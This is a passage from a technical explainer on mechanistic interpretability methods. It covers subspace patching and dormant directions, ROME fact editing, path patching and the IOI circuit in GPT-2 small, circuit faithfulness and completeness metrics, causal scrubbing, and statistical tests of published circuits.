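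That loss arises because the remainder is used at its reduced length. The formula for subspace patching requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to that length gives an output of 5, with no loss. (A footnote in the reply claims that rescaling would increase the loss, but in this example it removes it.) The objection still applies in a different form. After rescaling, the illusory diagonal leaves exactly the same remainder and also gives 5, so the test cannot distinguish the right direction from the wrong one. This is because the output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer. GPT-2 small's MLP writes to 768 dimensions, so the test can distinguish more there.

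Wu and colleagues also argue that real activations vary in many ways that later layers ignore, and that training does not force this variation to disappear. A direction that faithfully follows how activations vary will often have a large component that later layers ignore, so such a component alone is no reason to distrust the direction. They add that a network can have more than one correct description. For example, the expression $x - x + x$ copies $x$, and either the first or the last term can be described as doing the copying.

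Makelov and colleagues concede that there is no agreed definition of a true explanation, and that the MLP might contain two meaningful signals that normally cancel. They think such cancellation is unlikely because it would have to be nearly exact in MLP after MLP, and because the effect appears even with random weights. Wu and colleagues' argument about ignored parts does not explain the random-weights result.

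The reply is right that ordinary patches can have the same problem. Grant and colleagues give an example in which the output is $h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4$. In an unpatched run, the first two neurons always have equal values, so they cancel and the output depends only on the last two. Yet copying only $h_2$ from $(3, 3, -1, -1)$ into $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ changes the output from 1 to −1, which is the donor's output. Grant and colleagues expect perfect cancellation to be rare in practice.

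Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 small weak. The MLP patches changed at most 4.2% of answers, whereas their own DAS studies often reach about 85% accuracy, so they would treat 4% as a failed search. Makelov and colleagues reply that one component can carry half of the signal without changing the answer, and that three such components would change it. Both points are reasonable. A researcher who judged the MLP direction by accuracy would have discarded it, so the IOI result is not a good example of DAS misleading its users. The objection is weaker for factual recall, where the patches did change the answers.

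Part of the disagreement is about what a successful patch proves. It directly proves that changing the direction can control the output, but it is not enough to prove that the model uses that direction on ordinary inputs. The comparisons with the whole component and with random weights are evidence against that second claim. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, is an author of both the reply and the 2024 conference paper, in which Makelov and colleagues recommend that researchers use DAS in the residual stream and do further tests of what a direction does. The residual stream is safer because every earlier component's signal to later layers at the patched position has to pass through it, so a patch there cannot add a new route alongside the old one.

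### When the map does the work

DAS allows only linear changes of coordinates, so it might miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form. A more flexible map might find that information. However, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without the linear restriction, any neural network can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm, under fairly weak assumptions.

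One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. The activation then determines the input, so a sufficiently flexible map can recover the input, carry out the algorithm itself and convert the result into an activation that produces the desired output. In that case, the patch succeeds because the map has done the computation.

Experiments by Sutter and colleagues support this. On the IOI task, their maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. On a simpler task of judging equality, non-linear maps exceeded 80% in untrained networks. The original DAS study had found the first layer easier to align than later ones, but this difference disappeared with flexible maps.

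In the Pythia models, the maps needed for a perfect score became simpler during training. This suggests that how simple a map can be is more informative than whether one exists. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Restricting the search to linear maps avoids the theorem only by assuming that models store information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they don't always. The random-weights result in GPT-2 small also shows that a linear search can find a working direction in an untrained layer when the layers around it are trained.

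A high score therefore needs a baseline. To see how much of the score the map can achieve by itself, researchers can run the same search on a randomly initialised copy of the model, using the same kind of map and the same amount of training data.

### Finding a fact and editing it

If restoring an MLP's activation brings back a fact, it seems natural to edit that MLP to change the fact. Meng and colleagues made this step in 2022. After causal tracing had pointed to MLPs in the early-middle layers of GPT-2 XL, they introduced ROME, a method that changes a fact by editing the output matrix of one MLP:

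$$W'_{\text{out}} = W_{\text{out}} + a\,b^\top$$

The edit adds $(b \cdot x)\,a$ to the MLP's output for every activation $x$. The dot product $b \cdot x$ is large when $x$ represents the subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and $a$ pushes the model towards the new answer, such as "Rome". This is called a rank-1 edit because it is built from a single pair of vectors.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that rank-1 edits also work in layers where the fact does not appear to be stored. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited layer held the fact, and a peak in a patching plot is a poor guide to which layer to edit.

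Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation based on dormant directions. A subspace patch adds $(v \cdot h_d - v \cdot h_r)\,W_{\text{out}}v$ to the MLP's output. Like the edit, this is a fixed vector multiplied by a number that depends on the activation. The patch and the edit need only a combination of neurons that responds to the subject and an output direction that later layers turn into the new answer. Many layers have both, because information about the subject passes through them in the residual stream.

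To test the connection, they approximated each ROME edit by an intervention on one direction, which is slightly more general than a patch because it sets the value along the direction to zero and allows the vector to have any length. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, the intervention closely matched the edits in its effect on the new answer's probability, the direction it responded to and the overall change to the model. Without the part that the output matrix ignores, every success score fell below 0.001, on a scale where 1 means that the new answer gets all the probability.

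They also did the reverse, turning successful patches into permanent edits. The model's predictions were nearly the same with the edit as with the patch, even though the edit applies at every token and the patch applied at only one.

This convincingly explains how an edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact, but it doesn't show that the MLPs highlighted by causal tracing are irrelevant. The approximation worked best in layers after the tracing peak at around layer 16, and an edit could overwrite a stored fact in one layer and add a new association in another.

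Later work gives another reason to distinguish editing a model from understanding it. Two 2023 studies cited by Makelov and colleagues found that changing one fact often fails to change others that follow from it. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome may still answer questions about the surrounding area as if the tower were in Paris. We would expect such failures if the edit adds a new response to the subject and leaves the old knowledge in place. They could also occur after an edit in the right layer if the model stores related facts separately.

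An edit is meant to change the model, so activating a dormant route is not a flaw in it. It makes sense to choose a layer for editing by trying several and comparing the results on paraphrases, related facts and unrelated facts. Patching is the sensible way to find where an unedited model recalls a fact, but that layer may not be the best one to edit.

### Checking for an abnormal route

The easiest check is to patch the whole component that contains the direction. If the direction has a large effect and the whole component has almost none, the patch has separated signals that normally cancel or that later layers normally ignore together. This suggests that the patch acts through a route the model does not normally use, but does not prove it, because real components sometimes oppose each other, as the name movers and negative name movers do. Repeating the search with the component's weights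 randomised helps to decide between these explanations. If the search succeeds just as well with random weights, the original success is little evidence about what the component learned.

Researchers can also check whether real activations vary along the part of the patched direction that later layers read. They isolate that part, rescale it to length 1 and plot the real activations along it. If the two groups of inputs hardly differ along this part, but the patch moves activations a long way along it, the patch is probably using a dormant direction. Plotting activations along the whole patched direction can hide this problem. In the two-coordinate example, real activations vary along the diagonal because the disconnected coordinate varies. In the residual stream, researchers can approximate what later layers read with the query, key or value matrices of the heads that should receive the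 signal.

To measure how far a patched activation lies from real ones, Grant and colleagues compare it with real activations from inputs that naturally have the intended combination of properties. A researcher can measure each patched vector's distance to its nearest real neighbour and count how many of these distances exceed a cutoff, such as the 95th percentile of the same distance for real vectors held out of the comparison set. The cutoff is arbitrary, and 5% of real vectors will exceed it by construction. A large distance may lie entirely in directions that don't affect later layers, so it makes sense to measure distance only in the directions that do. Even a small shift can activate a normally inactive neuron, so it also makes sense to list any neurons that are active in the patched run but not on comparable real inputs.

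Researchers can also reduce the distance between patched and real activations during the search. Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS that pulls each patched activation towards the average of real activations with the intended properties. In a language model, a small penalty reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering accuracy. In an artificial task with ten classes, training on the penalty alone cut the distance along the relevant dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% in both cases. The learned directions also transferred better to classes outside the training set. The penalty treats harmless and harmful divergence alike, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot reliably tell the two apart. They recommend reporting any divergence that later layers could read, and repeating the patch in varied contexts to look for side effects that the original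 prompts would not reveal.

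## From single components to paths and circuits

When a researcher patches a head, every later component that reads from the residual stream receives the new output. The measured effect combines everything the head does and doesn't show which later components used its output. Explaining a behaviour requires finding the connections between components, then testing whether the proposed components and connections are enough to produce it.

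### Two models that single patches cannot tell apart

Suppose components A, B and C affect an output. A and C are 0 in the recipient run and 1 in the donor run. In the first model, A acts only through B:

$$B = 3A, \qquad \text{output} = B + 2C$$

In the second, A acts on the output directly and B amplifies its effect:

$$B = A + 2C, \qquad \text{output} = 2A + B$$

| What the patch changes | First model | Second model |
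|---|---|---|
| A, for everything that reads it | 3 | 3 |
| B, for everything that reads it | 3 | 3 |
| C, for everything that reads it | 2 | 2 |
| A, only where the output reads it directly | 0 | 2 |
| A, only where B reads it | 3 | 1 |

Patching whole components one at a time gives the same results for both models, in either direction. The last two rows, which separate A's routes, come from path patching. The effects of A's two routes add up to its total effect of 3 because both models are linear. In a trained network the routes can interact, so their effects may not add up to the total.

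### Path patching step by step

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to find the connections in the IOI circuit. It measures the signal from one head, the sender, to a receiver, such as the query of a later head. The procedure takes four runs:

1. Run the model on the donor prompt and store the output of every head.
2. Run it on the recipient prompt and store the same outputs.
3. Run the recipient prompt again with the sender's output from the donor run. Freeze every other head at its output from step 2, but let the MLPs and layer norms recompute. Record the input that the receiver would get.
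4. Run the recipient prompt once more and overwrite only the receiver's input with the recorded value. Let the model compute everything else normally, including the sender and whatever comes after the receiver, and measure the output.

Freezing the other heads in step 3 blocks every route from the sender to the receiver that passes through another head. In step 4 the sender has its ordinary output again, so the change can reach the answer only through the receiver. The MLPs recompute in step 3, so a "direct" connection may still pass through one. If the receiver is the final residual stream, step 3 already gives the answer, so step 4 is unnecessary.

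Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, using donor prompts with three unrelated names and averaging over more than 200 prompt pairs:

| Receiver | Senders with large effects |
|---|---|
| Final residual stream | Name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, and negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10 |
| Queries of the name movers | S-inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 |
| Values of the S-inhibition heads | Two duplicate-token heads and two induction heads |
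| Keys of the induction heads, just after the first "John" | Previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11 |

One head can also have opposite effects along different paths. Duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 appear to help performance through the S-inhibition heads' values but hurt it through their keys. An ordinary patch would show only the net effect.

Path patching can still miss dormant backups. The eight backup name movers became the strongest senders to the output only when Wang and colleagues repeated the first search with the name movers removed.

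### Testing a whole set of paths

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths from input to output. Their example is a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to its input:

$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input $x$ appears four times, once for each path through the network. Giving each path its own copy of the input produces

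$$G(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

To test the claim that $f_1$ doesn't depend on the output of $f_0$, the researcher puts a different input into $x_3$ and keeps the other three the same. If the claim is right, the output doesn't change. For a larger hypothesis, the researcher lists the paths that matter and puts the different input into every other path. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so a complete expansion is often impractical.

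Let $U$ be the average change in the output when only the listed paths keep the original input, and $T$ the average change when none of them does. The share explained is

$$1 - \frac{U}{T}$$

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this score to test a standard explanation of induction heads, which help a model repeat a sequence. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", an induction head attends to the earlier "athan" and raises the logit for that token. In the simplest explanation, a previous-token head has marked "athan" as the token that follows "N", and the induction head attends to "athan" because of that mark. They tested this explanation in a two-layer model without MLPs, using 100,000 passages of ordinary text.

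| Hypothesis | Share explained |
|---|---|
| The simplest explanation | 28.2% |
| Also lets first-layer heads pass on the token at the position where they act | 48.6% |
| Also lets the match use the three most recent tokens | 55.2% |
| Also lets one induction head favour particular tokens whatever came before them | 73.5% |

On this scale, 0% means doing no better than assuming that the two induction heads do nothing, and 100% means the same prediction loss on every token. Looking at individual tokens led to the last refinement. The reduced model was worse at predicting names that had appeared earlier, such as "Newport", even when the preceding words didn't match. One head seemed to continue sequences and also make repetition more likely in general.

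The share explained is informative only alongside the number of paths, because a hypothesis that lists every path scores 100% by definition. In another experiment, GPT-2 small continued prompts such as "The organization estimates that 45-". Treating only heads 8.8 and 9.1 as important recovered 72.8%, and keeping eight of the 144 heads recovered 98.0%. The other 136 heads therefore add very little to this score on these prompts.

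### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The usual test of a proposed circuit is to noise everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Restoring the circuit's heads in a corrupted run is a less strict test. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* points out that the restored outputs can then affect the answer through connections outside the circuit.

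Wang and colleagues propose three criteria. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when only the circuit $C$ works normally, and $F(M)$ the average for the full model $M$. The notation $C \setminus K$ means the circuit $C$ without the set of components $K$.

- A circuit is faithful if $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small, so that it performs like the full model.
- It is complete if $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small for every set $K$ of its components, so that the circuit and the model still perform alike after losing the same parts.
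- It is minimal if every component $v$ matters in some situation. For each $v$ there must be a set $K$ of other components for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large.

Suppose a model has five heads. Heads 1 and 2 form one route to the answer, heads 3 and 4 form another, and head 5 has no effect on it. The logit difference is 4 if at least one route is intact and 0 otherwise.

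| Proposed circuit | Faithfulness gap | Largest completeness gap | Minimality score of the least useful head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads 1 and 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Heads 1 to 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Heads 1 to 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three circuits are perfectly faithful. The first is incomplete, because removing head 1 breaks the circuit while the full model switches to the other route. The third isn't minimal, because head 5 never makes a difference. In the second, removing head 1 alone changes nothing, but removing it when head 3 is already gone lowers the logit difference from 4 to 0, so head 1 belongs in the circuit.

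The IOI circuit shows why faithfulness isn't enough. Its faithfulness gap of 0.46 is the source of the 87% figure. Wang and colleagues compared it with a smaller circuit that left out the backup and negative name movers and some of the other heads. The smaller circuit had a gap of only 0.1, so it looks better on faithfulness alone. But when they removed whole kinds of heads, or random sets of heads, the full model did much better than the smaller circuit, which showed that the circuit was missing parts. A worst-case search found large completeness gaps in both circuits. All 26 heads in the larger circuit passed a lenient minimality test, each changing the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value in some situation.

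Papers use "faithfulness" for different quantities, so a score is ambiguous without its formula. Faithfulness as defined above is a gap, so 0 is best, but the MIB benchmark reports a ratio, where 1 is best.

### Causal scrubbing

A circuit can pass all three tests even if its description of what the heads do is wrong, because the tests check only which parts matter. Causal scrubbing (Chan et al., 2022) also tests what information each part carries. The researcher states which feature of the input each component represents, then replaces the component's activation with one from another input that has the same value of that feature. If the component carries only that feature, the behaviour should persist. A full test does this throughout the circuit at once and replaces activations outside the circuit with ones from unrelated inputs.

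Wang and colleagues ran some similar experiments on one group of heads at a time. They claimed that the duplicate-token and induction heads signal where the repeated name first appeared, not which name it is. Two results support this claim. Patching in these heads' outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position had less than 8% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads. When the position changed instead of the name, patching had at least 88% of that effect.

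The same claim would not hold for the S-inhibition heads. The table shows the model's logit difference after Wang and colleagues patched in those heads' outputs from sentences where one or both signals had changed.

| Repeated name signalled by the patch | Original position | Opposite position |
|---|---|---|
| Original name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

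If the heads carried only position, the three values in each column would be equal. A random name lowers the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45, so these heads carry some information about the name too. Wang and colleagues fitted the results with

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,s_{\text{name}}$$

where each $s$ is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the opposite one, and $s_{\text{name}}$ is 0 for a random name. Position therefore has more than twice the weight of the name.

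Causal scrubbing needs activations from many inputs, while path patching needs only two inputs at a time. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe path patching as the special case of causal scrubbing that makes no claim about what the components represent. Path patching takes less compute, but it can't reject a circuit that has the right components if only the explanation of what they represent is wrong.

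### How the method changes the score

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. It then varied the test of the IOI circuit, in addition to comparing averages with single-sentence activations:

| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well above 100% when the test also specifies token positions |
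| Ablate heads outside the circuit at every position, and circuit heads at no position | Lower |
| Use only prompts where the giver's name comes first, instead of second | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt and then average, instead of dividing the averages | Much higher |

The result above 100% is awkward because it comes from the version of the test that best matches Wang and colleagues' claim, which describes the circuit in terms of connections and positions. A test of connections also cuts links between circuit heads if those links aren't part of the circuit. The high score suggests that some of these links work against the right answer.

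The score also varies widely between prompts. The middle half of the scores spans up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reach tens of thousands of percent, probably because the full model's logit difference on those prompts is close to zero. The average of 87% is therefore a poor prediction of the score on any one prompt.

Even in a model with a known circuit, which connections count as part of the circuit can depend on the method. One small model compiled with Tracr outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter "x". The connection from its input to one attention head carries only the tokens' positions, which are the same for every input. Patching that connection from another input therefore changes nothing, but setting it to zero destroys the position information. An earlier study had counted the connection as part of the true circuit, so three automated search methods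 based on patching seemed to make mistakes. A later paper made all three methods score connections and compared their results with the circuit that patching requires, which they recovered perfectly.

The paper concludes that a set of prompts doesn't define a best circuit until the researcher also chooses the ablation method and the measure. Some choices follow from the claim. For example, a researcher who claims that a circuit is made of connections has to test connections. Others depend on the research question, such as whether the circuit should include the parts that make the model produce a name at all.

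Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute much of this instability to interactions between components. When they noised the heads outside the IOI circuit, they measured a fall of 1.44, about three times the gap of 0.46 in the original test, which used averages and specified token positions. Their noising sweep with unrelated names ranked all four induction heads in the top 26, but none would rank there with swapped names.

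### Formal tests of six circuits

A score of 87% doesn't show whether a circuit is good enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the ideal properties of a circuit into three statistical tests:

- Equivalence asks whether the circuit and the full model outscore each other equally often.
- Independence asks whether the model without the circuit has lost all the information relevant to the task. If it has, its scores should be unrelated to the full model's.
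- Minimality asks whether removing any one connection matters less than removing a random connection that the researchers had added to the circuit.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled with Tracr | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python docstrings | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (years) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

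The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model but ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that always scored slightly below the model would therefore fail, while one with large errors in both directions could pass. Passing any of these tests means only that the test found no significant violation. This is more likely with a small sample, so failures are more informative than passes.

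The IOI circuit's failure on Shi and colleagues' minimality test is consistent with Wang and colleagues' result, because the two papers define minimality differently. Shi and colleagues remove one connection from an otherwise intact circuit. In the five-head example, head 1's connection would count as unnecessary under this test because the other route still works, even though head 1 meets Wang and colleagues' definition. A circuit with real backups is therefore very unlikely to pass.

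Some connections seem unnecessary. In two of the four circuits from trained models, removing 20% of the connections hardly affected how well the circuit approximated the model. Shi and colleagues also developed more flexible tests that compare a circuit with random ones, and concluded that the published circuits differ greatly from random parts of the model. The evidence supports treating the published circuits as useful approximations, but not as complete or exact accounts.

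### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one circuit can pass the same test. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a model that decides by a majority vote among identical components. If there are five components and they always agree, any three determine the result, whatever the other two do. There are ten ways to choose three components from five, so ten circuits of the same size are perfectly faithful and get the same score.

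A completeness test would show that each of these circuits is missing voters, because removing the circuit's three voters from the full model still leaves two. But a circuit of realistic size has too many subsets to check them all, so a researcher can rarely rule out alternatives this way.

The sample of prompts can also affect the result. Vaidyanathan and colleagues list data subsamples, prompt distributions and ablation methods among the known sources of variation in circuit evaluations, citing a 2026 study by Méloux and colleagues and other work.

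Researchers can check a circuit's stability by repeating the whole search on resampled prompts and counting how often each connection appears. If a connection appears in 95 of 100 searches, its presence depends little on the choice of prompts. If it appears in only 40, researchers should look at what replaces it in the other 60. When one connection tends to appear only if another is absent, the two may be substitutes, and noising both together would test that. A stable result can still depend on the ablation method, so researchers should vary that too.

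### Published circuits as an answer key

Researchers often judge new methods by whether they recover a published circuit, which assumes that the published account is correct. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) examined this assumption while testing an automated researcher built on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 language model. They gave the agent the components of six published circuits, and it had to work out what each component does using patching, attention patterns and a tool that converts activations into token predictions. A second language model compared the agent's answers with the published descriptions. The answers often matched, but some of the mismatches were not due to errors by the agent.

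One published analysis of IOI in Pythia-160M calls head 2.6 a previous-token head. The agent's experiments didn't consistently support this, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 samples of general text. It attended most strongly to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The head could still play that role on IOI sentences, but the label is too simple as a general description. The original study of another circuit, which tracks which object is in which box, described several heads as fetching the object's name, but they didn't do so consistently either.

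Agreement with the published account can be misleading too. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any experiments, it listed specific heads and their roles from memory. To see whether the agent relied on this knowledge, they mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. Its accuracy changed little until the mixture was 70% scrambled, then fell sharply. The agent therefore used the experiments to some extent, but recall may have helped when the evidence was partly corrupted.

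Haklay and colleagues also tested the published groupings without relying on anyone's descriptions. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They measured the effect of swapping the weights that control where a head attends and, separately, the weights that control what it writes. The silhouette score below is 1 if heads are much more interchangeable within their own group than with the nearest other group, around 0 if there is no difference, and negative if they fit another group better.

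| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups, average | Agent's groups, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms, GPT-2 small | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects, GPT-2 medium | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Objects in boxes, LLaMA-7B | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

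The published groups are clearly better than random ones, but none scores above 0.21, so even the IOI groups aren't sharply separate by this measure. The agent's best run out of 15 beat the published groups on three circuits, but picking the best run favours the agent, and on average the published groups did better on all five. Exchanging weights is also an imperfect test, since two heads may do the same job while reading and writing in different directions. The results support using published circuits as a reference for new methods, but not treating every disagreement as an error.

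### What a circuit claim has to state

"GPT-2 small does IOI with 26 heads" leaves out most of what Wang and colleagues tested. The full claim has five parts:

| Part of the claim | For the IOI circuit |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Sentences from a fixed set of templates, with names, places and objects that are each one token long |
| Measure | The logit difference between the two names, averaged over prompts before calculating the percentage |
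| Replacement value | Each head's average at the same position, over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names |
| Size | 26 heads at particular token positions, which make up 1.1% of all combinations of head and position, plus every MLP |
| Share of the behaviour recovered | 87% on average |

Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs intact, and the model can't do the task if every MLP after the first is removed. The 1.1% is therefore the circuit's share of the pairs of attention heads and token positions, not of the whole model. If a circuit is made of connections, its size should be counted in connections, and the test should ablate connections too. Reports should also show how the share recovered varies across prompts, because an average of 87% can include many prompts on which the circuit behaves quite differently from the model.
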